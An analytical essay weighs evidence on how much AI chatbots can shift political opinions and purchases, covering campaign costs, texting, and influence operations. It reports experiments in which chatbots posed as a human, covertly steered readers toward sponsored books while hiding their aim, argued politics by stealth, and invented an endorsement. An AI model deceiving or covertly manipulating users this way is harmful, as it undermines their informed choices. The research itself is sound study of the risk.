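Competition is the most obvious counteracting force in politics. Suppose two rival campaigns use chatbots that each persuade 5% of the voters they talk to. One campaign reaches 10 million voters and gains 500,000, while the other reaches 8 million and gains 400,000. The first campaign's net gain is 100,000 voters, a fifth of the number it persuaded. If both campaigns reached the same number of voters, the net change would be zero.

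Field evidence is compatible with this kind of cancellation but cannot prove it. According to the research notes *Persuasion and Messaging Effects on Climate and Political Attitudes*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) found that removing political advertisements from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 American election had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or behaviour. The advertisements may have been too weak to matter, or each side's may have worked but offset the other's. Removing only one party's advertisements would help show which explanation is right.

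For opposing campaigns to cancel out, both sides need similar tools and audiences. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* suggests that governments, large companies and rich campaigns may get the best systems first. Even if every campaign has equal access, the companies that supply the models could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A rival campaign could not easily offset this, because it would be using the same models. Obscure policy questions are also vulnerable, since there may be no organised opposition.

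Even a tied contest can be harmful. In the example above, the two chatbots changed the minds of 900,000 people, for a net shift of 100,000. If they did so by deception, all 900,000 were victims of it, whatever the effect on the result.

### Persuasion that replaces other persuasion

People who talk to a chatbot might otherwise have met a canvasser, watched an advertisement or argued with a relative. The formula measures the chatbot's effect against no persuasion at all, so it overstates the change when the chatbot replaces other persuasion for the same side.

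The AI's full effect was almost 13 scale points, 5.9 more than that of professional canvassers. A campaign that replaces canvassers with an AI to speak to the same people gains roughly those 5.9 points, less than half the full effect. If the AI talks to people whom no canvasser would have reached, the campaign gains roughly the full effect. Most of the benefit may then come from reaching more people, through the extra conversations that cheap AI makes possible.

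Replacement can also increase the effect. If a voter spends an evening with a partisan chatbot and misses the other side's advertisements, the campaign gains from both its own argument and its opponent's absence. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders did and others made far less accurate ones, so a chatbot could leave voters better or worse informed than the canvassing it replaced. They list how often AI displaces other persuasion as an unresolved question, and no one can convert an effect per conversation into a net effect on society without answering it.

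### Close elections

The number of people a campaign must win over to change an election's result depends on how close the race is, so a few hundred may be enough in one election and thousands too few in another. Each person who switches from one of two candidates to the other changes the margin by two votes, so the 5,000 people in the worked example change it by 10,000. In an electorate of 100 million, that changes the result only if the margin would otherwise be within about 0.01 percentage points.

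Nobody knows the margin in advance, so it makes more sense to estimate the probability that the chatbot changes the winner. Suppose that, without the chatbot, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between a loss by 2 million votes and a win by 2 million. Winning over 5,000 people, which shifts the margin by 10,000 votes, then has a 0.25% chance of changing the winner. Winning over 500,000 people would raise that chance to 25%.

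A small effect won't always decide a close election, but it can still matter across many of them. If winning over 5,000 people has a 0.25% chance of changing the result of one such election, doing so in 400 of them would change one result on average. A campaign that knew which places were closest could do better by concentrating its conversations there. This version of the scale argument is stronger than the one based on a 5-point swing, because it requires only a modest shift in the right place. It also requires a good forecast of where that place is and enough willing listeners who live there.

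Fundraising has no such threshold. A charity keeps every extra pound, so its income rises steadily with the number of successful conversations, even when each one brings in only pennies.

### Errors multiply too

Arguments from scale have a statistical weakness. Multiplying a small effect by millions also multiplies any error in measuring it.

If a chatbot has no effect, but one participant in every 200 gives the answer they think the researchers want, the experiment will tend to show an effect of 0.5 percentage points. Applying that result to 100 million voters gives an estimate of half a million people persuaded, when the true number is zero.

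A large experiment might not expose the mistake. With 10,000 people in each group and opinion evenly divided, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 1.4 percentage points in either direction, or 1.4 million voters in an electorate of 100 million. A true effect of 0.1 points would still be 100,000 voters, but distinguishing it from zero would take about 1.9 million people in each group. Larger samples also reduce only random error. If one participant in 200 gives a false answer to please the researchers, the resulting half-point error remains however many people take part.

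Funder and Ozer acknowledge this problem even though they defend small effects. They calculate that a study needs about 1,500 people to distinguish an r of 0.05 from zero, and warn that the smaller an effect is, the more likely it is to come entirely from a flaw in the experiment. Davis-Stober et al. (2023) compared published findings in psychology, neuroscience and medicine with conclusions drawn at random. Findings that involved small effects were indistinguishable from the random conclusions, even assuming that all the effects were real. It is even harder to test whether effects accumulate. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, concluded that detecting the combined effect of several doses of partisan media would take an unrealistic number of participants.

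Primbs and colleagues add that in large psychological datasets almost all variables correlate slightly with each other, perhaps as strongly as 0.10 in some fields. Random assignment removes most of this background correlation from persuasion experiments, but participants can still bias the results by guessing the study's purpose or by dropping out of one group more than another.

These flaws matter much less for the large effects in laboratory studies. A half-point bias hardly changes an estimate of 13 points. In the contest with human experts, part of the AI's effect was still measurable months later, which would be odd if people had only been trying to please the researchers. The flaws matter most for the tiny effects that scale arguments often depend on. A null result cannot rule out a shift of 0.1 points, and a measured shift of 0.5 points may be entirely due to bias.

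## What it costs to get people into a conversation

Most persuasion experiments cannot measure the engagement rate because the researchers pay everyone to take part. Chen and colleagues first used surveys to test how much a chatbot changed people's views, then measured the engagement rate by advertising conversations with it to strangers on social media. They recorded how many people accepted and what each conversation cost.

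### Chatbots against campaign videos

The team recruited 5,198 people for their first experiment in December 2024 through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants. One group watched an unrelated video. Another watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who could not afford college because they were undocumented. The other two groups talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chatbot told one of these groups it was an AI and posed to the other as Nicole, a 34-year-old schoolteacher in El Paso.

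The chatbot's instructions, drawn largely from training materials for human canvassers, were to write simply, keep each reply under about 60 words, ask for the participant's views and name the emotions it detected. They also included rebuttals to common objections. In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 258 words and the participant wrote about 99.

On a five-point scale of support for the policy, the chatbot moved people by 0.363 points and the video by 0.349. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.206 and 0.196. Chance could easily explain the difference between the chatbot and the video at both times. The chatbot moved people just as far when it posed as a human.

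A three-minute video is longer than most campaign advertisements, so the team ran a second experiment in March 2025 with real advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It had 5,267 participants, covered three issues and used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The chatbot raised support for in-state tuition by 20.3 percentage points and the advertisement raised it by 19.1. For arguments against a $15 minimum wage, the effects were 12.5 and 9.7 points. On letting transgender people use the restroom that matches the gender they live as, the advertisement did better, by 9.8 points to 6.0. Averaged across the three issues, the two methods' effects differed by only 0.1 percentage points, although the conversations could run for eight minutes.

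### Finding people who would talk

In February 2025 the team spent $199.74 on advertisements through Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to chat with an AI. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and 650 people clicked, but only 55 typed anything to the chatbot. Conversations cost $3.68 on average, including about five cents to run the model.

A month later the team tried again and offered $1 to anyone who had a conversation. The advertisement was seen by 8,253 people, and 248 took the survey, but 59% of those sent the chatbot no messages. The other 102 wrote at least one message, and 73 of them wrote at least two. The team sent out 168 gift cards, so at least 66 people received one without writing a message. The cost was $2.64 per conversation of at least one message, or $3.67 per conversation of at least two. Recruiting through Prolific was cheapest, at $2.39.

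To turn these prices into a cost per persuaded voter, Chen and colleagues assumed that each conversation raises support by 5 percentage points, roughly what remained of the first experiment's effect after five weeks. At that rate it takes 20 conversations to persuade one person, which costs $48 through Prolific, $53 with the paid Meta advertisement and $74 with the unpaid one. (On the tuition question alone about 7 points remained. Using that figure would cut the cost of chatbots and videos alike by more than a quarter.)

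For the video, campaign practitioners told the team that a thousand views of an unskippable YouTube ad had recently cost about $50, or five cents a view. The team assumed that only 1% of the survey effect would remain outside the survey. A 5-point effect then becomes 0.05 points, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 views, at a cost of $100.

Recruitment makes up almost all of the chatbot's cost. Running the model accounts for about five cents of the $2.39 to $3.68, so a cheaper model would save a campaign almost nothing. The supply of recruits is also limited. Prolific had around 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would win over about 5,500.

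If the paid Meta advertisement reached 130 million American adults and they responded as the first 8,253 people had, about 1.1 million would write at least two messages and 57,000 would change their minds. A month on YouTube would reach 42 million viewers and change the minds of 21,000. These totals seem to conflict with the paper's conclusion that conventional advertising is much easier to scale. But the Meta total assumes that half the country's adults would respond as people did in a two-day trial. Chen and colleagues suggest that this total may be an upper bound, because people respond more readily to a university than to other sponsors. The YouTube total depends heavily on the 1% assumption.

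### A discount for the advertisement and none for the chatbot

Chen and colleagues got the 1% by surveying 12 academics and campaign practitioners. The researchers told them that a video had raised support for an immigration policy by 16 percentage points in an experiment, and asked how much of that effect would remain in a real campaign, one day after someone saw the video as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers chose the lowest answer because field studies often find minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. They applied no discount to the chatbot. The paper acknowledges both choices, but its result depends on them.

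The table below redoes the calculation with the same discount on both sides. This version is not in the paper, but it uses the paper's prices and 5-point effect.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertisement, cost per persuaded voter | Chatbot, cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800 to $7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340 to $530 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $80 to $120 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |

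The paper's headline compares the advertisement in the top row with the chatbot in the bottom row. Within any single row, the advertisement is 48 to 74 times cheaper, because a view costs five cents and a conversation costs dollars. Even a chatbot that kept its whole effect would be more cost-effective only if the advertisement kept less than about 2% of its own.

Better models narrow this gap only a little, since even the newer chatbots in the 2026 benchmark were at most a little over twice as persuasive as an advertisement. In the same benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots had much larger effects when arguing for a policy than against it, so the cost would depend on which side a campaign was on.

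The same discount may not suit both methods, however. The experts were judging a video, and one reason to expect a weaker effect outside a survey is that people ignore advertisements. The researchers told participants to watch carefully, while someone waiting for a YouTube clip can look away. Anyone who replies to a chatbot has given it at least some attention, and the campaign has already paid to reach the people who didn't reply. Applying the full 14% to chatbots therefore counts some of the inattention twice.

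The advertisement's discount also double-counts some of the fading. The experts estimated how much of the immediate effect would remain after a day, but the team applied the discount to an effect that had already been fading for five weeks. Correcting this would make advertisements look even cheaper.

Assuming that the chatbot keeps its full effect is too generous, at least on Meta. A person who writes one message and leaves has not had the conversation that participants had in the experiment. The team compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those who came from Meta. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026), which reports on the study after its publication in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, adds that people who meet an AI in a scientific study may think it more neutral than they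 would otherwise, an advantage that a campaign's own chatbot would not have.

A discount near zero is defensible for conversations bought through Prolific, because a campaign would be hiring the same kind of people in the same way. For everyone else, the true figure is probably between 14% and 100%. If half of the effect remained, a persuaded voter would cost about $100 to $150, far more than the experts' median of $7 for an advertisement.

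### From policy opinions to votes

Chen and colleagues call the people they would persuade "votes", although their experiments measured support for policies. Votes for a well-known candidate are harder to change. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, each chatbot shifted stated votes by only about 1.5 percentage points. At that rate, a vote would cost roughly $150 to $240, even if the effect held outside the survey and did not fade.

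Field experiments, in which researchers choose at random which voters a real campaign contacts, give a lower estimate of persuasion. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier experiments and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. They then ran nine of their own, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average was again zero. If that holds for AI, paying any of the prices in the table would not win a vote in a general election. But the estimate covers advertisements and human campaigners, and in surveys recent chatbots have been more persuasive than both.

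Some people may also be persuadable even when the average effect is zero. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the canvassing organisation Working America ran early experiments to find out who could be persuaded, then concentrated on those people. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes in the presidential race per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition would have. Chen and colleagues assumed that every chatbot conversation would have an effect of about that size on views about a policy, whereas Working America needed careful experiments to achieve it on a vote. An AI that holds thousands of conversations could make such experiments cheaper, which may be a more realistic advantage than extra eloquence.

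### Chatbots that text voters

Campaigns began trying to use chatbots to talk with voters at scale in 2026, mostly by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who used chatbots to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI". The campaign gives a language model approved material, and the model can hold thousands of conversations a day. The campaign uses it to record what voters care about and sometimes to try to change their minds.

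The best-documented case is an election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court in April. A group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used a chatbot from the firm Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded. Deseret News (2026) reports that the conversations took less than three weeks, far faster than volunteers could have managed. But if one in 20 respondents changed sides, the rate Chen and colleagues assumed, the chatbot won only about 500 votes. Taylor won by a large margin, so the result doesn't show whether it did.

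Firms that sell the technology give more optimistic figures. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, Marty Santalucia of Vector Political says that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Santalucia also says that the firm sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both could be true if the firm texted the same people several times. The number of people matters more to a campaign than the number of texts, but vendors have little reason to publish the less flattering rate. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports that 1.7% of targeted voters responded in one midterm campaign.

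| Invitation | Offered to | Took part | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, unpaid | 14,523 accounts | 55 wrote at least once | 0.4% |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | 8,253 people | 102 wrote at least once | 1.2% |
| Wisconsin texts | 1.1 million voters | Over 10,000 replied | 0.9% |
| Vector Political texts | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| One midterm campaign's texts | Number unknown | Number unknown | 1.7% |

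The 1% engagement rate invented for the worked example was therefore about right. These rates somewhat overstate how well the campaigns drew people into conversation, because a reply may be only a question about the election date.

A more persuasive model would probably not raise the engagement rate much. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over once someone answers. By then about 99 people in 100 have ignored the message. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital campaigning, says political texting worked until campaigns overused it. One voter in Cleveland described getting up to five such messages a day. If chatbots make texting more attractive to campaigns, voters will get even more texts, and the engagement rate could fall.

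Disclosing the use of AI may also make people less likely to answer. Campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message if they are dealing with a virtual assistant. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the label did not make the chatbot's arguments less persuasive, but participants were paid to stay. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with had contacted them, through either a human or an AI chatbot. It reports that people viewed the approach more negatively when it came through AI. Reactions to an imagined message are only a rough guide to whether people would answer a real one.

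### What elections and propaganda campaigns can reveal

Tadepalli's argument from the 2026 midterms depends on when AI-generated advertisements would have changed minds. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on these advertisements, and Republicans paid for most of them. If the advertisements had changed minds late in the race, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but Democrats beat theirs by about four points in key races.

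Polling errors are weak evidence on this question. A voter whom an advertisement persuaded in September would have told pollsters so in October, so only persuasion in the last days could make the result differ from the polls. Polls also miss because the wrong mix of people answers them or because turnout differs from what pollsters expected, and either problem could hide a Republican gain. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements.

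The expected effect of chatbots is also too small for polls to detect. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters in a state where 2.5 million people vote. If 1% reply and 5% of those switch to the campaign's side, it gains 500 voters and the margin moves by 1,000 votes. That is 0.04 percentage points, a hundredth of a four-point polling error. The midterm results are evidence against the idea that AI can swing a state by several points, but they can't be used to tell whether a chatbot has a modest effect or none.

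Covert propaganda is another test, because the governments behind it have money and few scruples. OpenAI bans accounts that use ChatGPT for such operations. It still rates the operations on the Breakout Scale, the six-point scale from its first report that Tadepalli cited. In a report on a China-linked cluster of accounts called "Tech and Tariffs", OpenAI put the activity in Category One, which means it stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading further.

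OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two more clusters that probably came from China. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) covers accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

These operators often use ChatGPT for office work, which saves them labour but doesn't bring them an audience. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), one group used it to write posts, but also to automate logins, extract usernames from text, format data for worksheets and polish reports on its own work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) finds that such groups typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

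These reports cover only the operations that OpenAI caught, and the most careful operators may be the least likely to appear in them. The Breakout Scale also measures how far material spreads, not how much it affects each reader. A chatbot that won people's trust in private messages could change many minds without being rated above Category One. Whether networks of fake accounts can influence people through repetition alone is a separate question.

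### Attention, and people who already use chatbots

The low response rates fit Simon's argument that getting people's attention is the hard part. Tadepalli adds that people in experiments volunteer for long, information-dense conversations and treat the AI as a trusted source, while a canvasser has to get people interested before they close the door.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) extends the argument to politics as a whole. It predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news however widely AI spreads, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. It predicts larger effects from cheaper production and monitoring for groups that used to lack the means. OpenAI's reports support the claim about production, while the claim about audiences is a forecast, although every engagement rate in the table above is consistent with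 it.

The strength of the argument depends on who starts the conversation. More than a billion people now use AI, and they open chatbots without being paid or prompted by an advertisement or text message. If recruitment costs nothing, a conversation costs only the five cents needed to run the model, the same as one view of a YouTube advertisement. At a 5-point effect, each persuaded voter would then cost about $1. Most of these conversations have nothing to do with politics, but some voters ask for advice. Matt Lusty, a political consultant in Utah, told Deseret News that in 2024 he asked ChatGPT whom to vote for as a "MAGA Republican". It recommended a candidate because of a Donald Trump endorsement that did not exist.

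Campaigns can't buy this attention directly, because they don't control the chatbot's arguments, but they can try to change the sources it draws on. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports on a study that urged campaigns to explain their candidates' positions more clearly online, since chatbots use campaign websites and party platforms and frequently cite YouTube clips of old interviews. This resembles search-engine marketing more than canvassing, and rival campaigns can do the same.

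The company that runs the chatbot has far more control, as does any government that can give that company orders. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* warns that state control over AI development could build a regime's preferred narratives into the technology. Such a government would not need to recruit anyone, so the difficulty of getting people into a conversation would offer little protection. The chatbot's arguments would still have to persuade people who had come for something else, and in Kalla's eight-week experiment such arguments had little effect.

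## Influence inside everyday chatbot use

People respond poorly to campaign texts and advertisements, but this would matter much less if a chatbot could change their political views while helping them with recipes and spreadsheets. Kalla's eight-week experiment on stealth persuasion, posted in November 2026, tested whether a chatbot could do this.

### The eight-week experiment

Kalla built a chatbot for the study and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the first group, the chatbot argued against each person's view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally, and without revealing its aim. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, and the third group then had one openly persuasive conversation.

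Stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (21 points). The third group came from the same pool and changed their minds readily when a chatbot argued with them openly, so the small stealth effect is probably not due to unusually stubborn participants or a policy that was unusually hard to argue about.

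The abstract gives no margin of error for either figure. It also doesn't report how often the topic came up, which model Kalla used, how many people dropped out, or how soon after the last exchange the rest answered the final questions.

If the three groups were equal and nobody dropped out, each had about 1,053 people. The standard error of the difference between two groups would then be √(2/1,053), or about 0.044 standard deviations, so the true stealth effect could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for people's earlier answers can narrow that range, but for the estimate of 0.034 to be clearly above zero, those answers would have to predict about 84% of the variation in the later ones, which is a lot for a political opinion. The experiment therefore probably can't distinguish the stealth effect from zero, though it does show that the effect is much smaller than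 that of an open conversation.

Participants in the stealth group could inspect the chatbot's reasons but not its purpose, so the experiment falls somewhere between persuasion and manipulation as Simon defines them.

### Why the stealth effect was so small

The simplest explanation is that most people rarely raised the topic. Kalla's figure is an average over everyone in the group, including anyone who never mentioned the policy during the eight weeks. If only one person in eleven ever received the argument, and it moved those people as far as an open conversation would have, the average would be about 0.033 standard deviations. So the result is compatible with a chatbot that is highly persuasive when it makes the argument but rarely makes it.

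The arguments may also have been weaker. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that writing more helped AI beat expert debaters. A chatbot that has to hide its aim loses most of that advantage, because it can't write six long replies full of statistics to someone who asked one question about a tax.

Users may also ignore a chatbot's arguments, a point Tadepalli makes in the subtitle of his essay, "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen." Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula may skip a paragraph about economic policy, while a participant in a persuasion experiment knows that the argument is the point of the conversation.

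But inattention could also help a persuader, because people who aren't on guard may not argue back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino argues that people see little point in disputing an AI's position because they think it is fixed. However, few people have strong feelings about exercise times, and a user whose politics are under attack may be more likely to object.

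The last possible explanation for the gap is decay. An argument from the second week of the experiment had about six weeks to fade, while the open conversation came at the end. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If 40% remained, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations would shrink to 0.14, which is still four times the stealth effect. Decay alone therefore probably can't explain the gap.

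These explanations can apply together. Suppose a quarter of the stealth group raised the topic once, a month before the final questions, and the chatbot's argument worked as well as an open conversation. If 40% of the effect remained, the average would be 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what Kalla found. If instead everyone discussed the policy every week, the same average would mean that stealth arguments hardly work.

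The chat logs could help to separate these possibilities. A fair comparison would include only the people in each group who raised economic policy. People who raise it probably differ from those who don't, so comparing those who raised it in the stealth group with everyone in the ordinary group would be misleading. The two chatbots should behave alike until the topic first comes up, so the stealth instructions could not have affected who raised it.

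### When 1 point beats 21

Those who favor lower forecasts, such as Kalla and Tadepalli, can point out that eight weeks is far longer than a typical persuasion experiment and that the chatbot could argue whenever it had the chance.

People who expect a large risk can start from the same numbers. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). That is roughly 130 million people. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever view each person held, whereas someone with a political goal would push everyone in the same direction. If half of users already agreed with that goal, 65 million would be left to persuade, and a 1-point effect would win over 650,000 of them on one issue. This total assumes a single persuader controls every chatbot, which no company does.

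Stealth persuasion should also be compared with what open persuasion would achieve outside a survey, where most people decline the conversation. If a share g of people accept and the conversation moves them by 21 points, the average effect on everyone offered it is 21 × g points. This equals the 1-point stealth effect when g is 1/21, or about 5%. If a smaller share accepts, the stealth chatbot has the larger average effect.

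When campaigns and researchers have invited strangers, well below 5% have accepted. If 1% accept, open persuasion has an average effect of 0.21 points, about a fifth of the stealth effect. So the stealth method, though weak in Kalla's experiment, might be more effective for whoever controls the chatbot.

This comparison holds only if the 1-point effect is real. The break-even rate is proportional to the true effect, which the experiment leaves quite uncertain.

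| True effect of stealth persuasion | Engagement rate at which open persuasion does equally well |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% |
| 0.5 points | 2.4% |
| 1 point | 4.8% |
| 3 points | 14% |
| 5 points | 24% |

If stealth influence has no true effect, even a handful of open conversations has a greater total effect than any amount of it. If its true effect is 0.2 points, the two methods would have about the same total effect at the engagement rates campaigns now get.

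The break-even rate also depends on the unit used to measure the effect. In standard deviations, it is 0.034/0.36, or about 9%, nearly twice the rate calculated from percentage points. Rounding can explain part of the difference, because an effect reported as 1 point could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. The rest may depend on how many people started close to the line between yes and no.

Fading effects would favour the stealth chatbot further, because it can keep arguing for as long as people use it, though repeated arguments may not add up. If an open conversation keeps only about 40% of its effect after a month, its 21 points become roughly 8, and the break-even rate rises to about 12%. But people who accept an invitation to talk about politics may be easier to move than average, which would lower the break-even rate.

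### An assistant that sells books

Shopping experiments have found much larger effects from undisclosed steering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular ebook readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest asked for recommendations from a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

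| How the sponsored books appeared | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| At the top of search results | 22.4% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade subtly and hide its aim | 40.7% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, so almost all of the effect came from the instruction to persuade. The labels did not reduce the effect by a statistically significant amount.

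The chatbot influenced readers as much by neglecting the other books as by praising the sponsored ones. Adding caveats about the alternatives and describing them flatly were the tactics that best predicted a reader choosing a sponsored book. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics and may have adapted them to readers who were already persuadable. When told to be subtle, the models wrote more evenly, and descriptions of sponsored books went from 67 words longer than those of other books to 29 words longer.

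Few people noticed the steering. Of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot, 22% reported any bias, as did 15% of those who talked to the subtle one. An earlier study, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), also had a chatbot promote particular books. In one of its experiments, 36% of people switched their choice, but most of them guessed that the chatbot was steering them (38.8% did not). Newer models may be better at hiding the steering, although the two experiments asked people about it in different ways.

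Salvi and colleagues' results help assess the explanations for Kalla's small effect. Compared with neutral descriptions in the same chatbot, open-ended persuasion added 34 percentage points and subtle persuasion added 14, so hiding the aim reduced the effect by about 60%. In Kalla's experiment, the stealth effect was about 95% smaller than the open one. If concealment reduces the effect by about the same proportion in politics as in bookselling, something else must also have weakened Kalla's stealth chatbot. The rarity of the topic is an obvious candidate, since Salvi and colleagues' participants had all come to talk about books.

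### Writing assistants and default answers

A chatbot can also influence people while helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some participants an assistant that suggested text as they typed and was set up to favour one side. Those participants' posts leaned towards that side, as did their answers to a survey afterwards.

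This kind of influence avoids the problem of inattention, because people have to read a suggestion to accept it and may come to see the argument as their own. But the survey came soon after the writing, so people may have wanted their answers to be consistent with what they had just written. The assistant was also on topic for the whole session, unlike Kalla's chatbot.

A chatbot's answers can lean one way politically even when nobody has given it a political aim. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,912 people read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests in the US for greater representation of ethnic minorities. Some read GPT-4o's default summaries, which the researchers had not asked it to make persuasive, and others read the Wikipedia entries. Those who read the summaries gave slightly more liberal opinions about the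 events than those who read Wikipedia.

The experiment shows that the two sources differ, but it can't establish which is slanted, since Wikipedia's editors also choose their wording. Both events are also obscure, so most readers probably had no firm opinion about them. Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, calls the effects modest but says they could compound for people who often use chatbots to look up facts, though the experiment didn't test this.

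When the researchers deliberately slanted the summaries, liberal framing shifted opinions among readers of every political leaning, but conservative framing had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives. A company trying to shift opinion might therefore get different results depending on the slant it chose.

If ordinary chatbot answers already influence people, Kalla's result doesn't estimate a chatbot's full effect on its users' politics. His comparison group used an unmodified chatbot, which may have had leanings of its own, so the 0.034 standard deviations measure only what the stealth instructions added.

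### Why a choice of book moves more than a political view

Much of the contrast between the two experiments comes from what counts as being persuaded. Suppose a reader would rate five books at 70, 69, 69, 68 and 67 out of 100. If a chatbot raises the reader's rating of the last book by 4 points, that book becomes their first choice. The same 4-point increase for an economic policy they rate at 30 brings it to 34, and they still oppose it.

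The readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment also had little reason to resist. After choosing a book, each could keep it or take a $1 bonus. Only 30% to 39% kept the book, although the catalogue's average price was $7.40, so most people apparently didn't care much which one they got. The share who kept it was about the same whether or not the chatbot had tried to persuade them. The researchers interpret this as a sign of genuine conviction, but it could equally mean that readers valued the promoted books and the alternatives about the same, and that most wanted the dollar more than either.

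Participants then learned which books were sponsored and could change their decision. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had first chosen to keep it. This was a fairly mild reaction to being tricked, but the participants had lost very little.

The chatbot also controlled the information readers saw. It showed them five books for each search, and the researchers asked them not to look up anything elsewhere. Readers made their choice within a session of about 11 minutes, before any of the effect could fade or a friend could recommend something else. By contrast, someone discussing economic policy has usually heard arguments about it before, knows where their party stands and may hear the other side again the next day.

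People's lack of prior knowledge probably matters more than whether a decision is commercial or political. Choosing between two unfamiliar candidates for a local court is in some ways more like choosing a book than choosing a president. The voter may have no preference, want to decide quickly and ask for a recommendation just before voting. Lin and colleagues found a large effect on an obscure ballot measure about psychedelics, which is consistent with this. McQue reports that chatbots recommended candidates to voters before the 2026 midterms and got some facts about voting wrong. Nobody has yet run Salvi and colleagues' experiment on a real ballot, with a chatbot secretly told to favour certain names.

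The effect could be much smaller for expensive purchases than for a free ebook, because someone choosing a mortgage, for example, has good reason to compare sources. Salvi and colleagues list financial products among the purchases they have not tested. They also note that they chose the sponsored books at random, and that a real advertiser might persuade more people by promoting books that suit each reader.

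### Control of the default assistant

A persuader who controls an assistant that people already use does not need to find an audience, and the book experiment shows that the persuader needs little control over the model. Salvi and colleagues made all five models effective at selling by changing only the system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before the user's first message. They found no significant differences in effectiveness between the models. Anyone who can edit those instructions could do the same, including the model's developer, a shop that builds its own assistant on the model, and perhaps an employee acting alone.

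Developers can go further, because they also control the model's training. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports a warning from the large British study's researchers that powerful actors with privileged access to post-training could gain a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion. The study's post-training made models more persuasive in open conversations, but it is unclear how much of that gain would carry over to brief asides.

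Commercial influence is likely to arrive first, since advertisers will pay for it. Language models are expensive to run, and Salvi and colleagues report that major companies are already testing sponsored content in chatbots. They cite estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) adds that advertising gives companies a reason to profile their users, and that a request for a quick weeknight recipe can suggest the user is a working parent. A company that builds such a system to sell books would also have most of what it needs to promote a policy.

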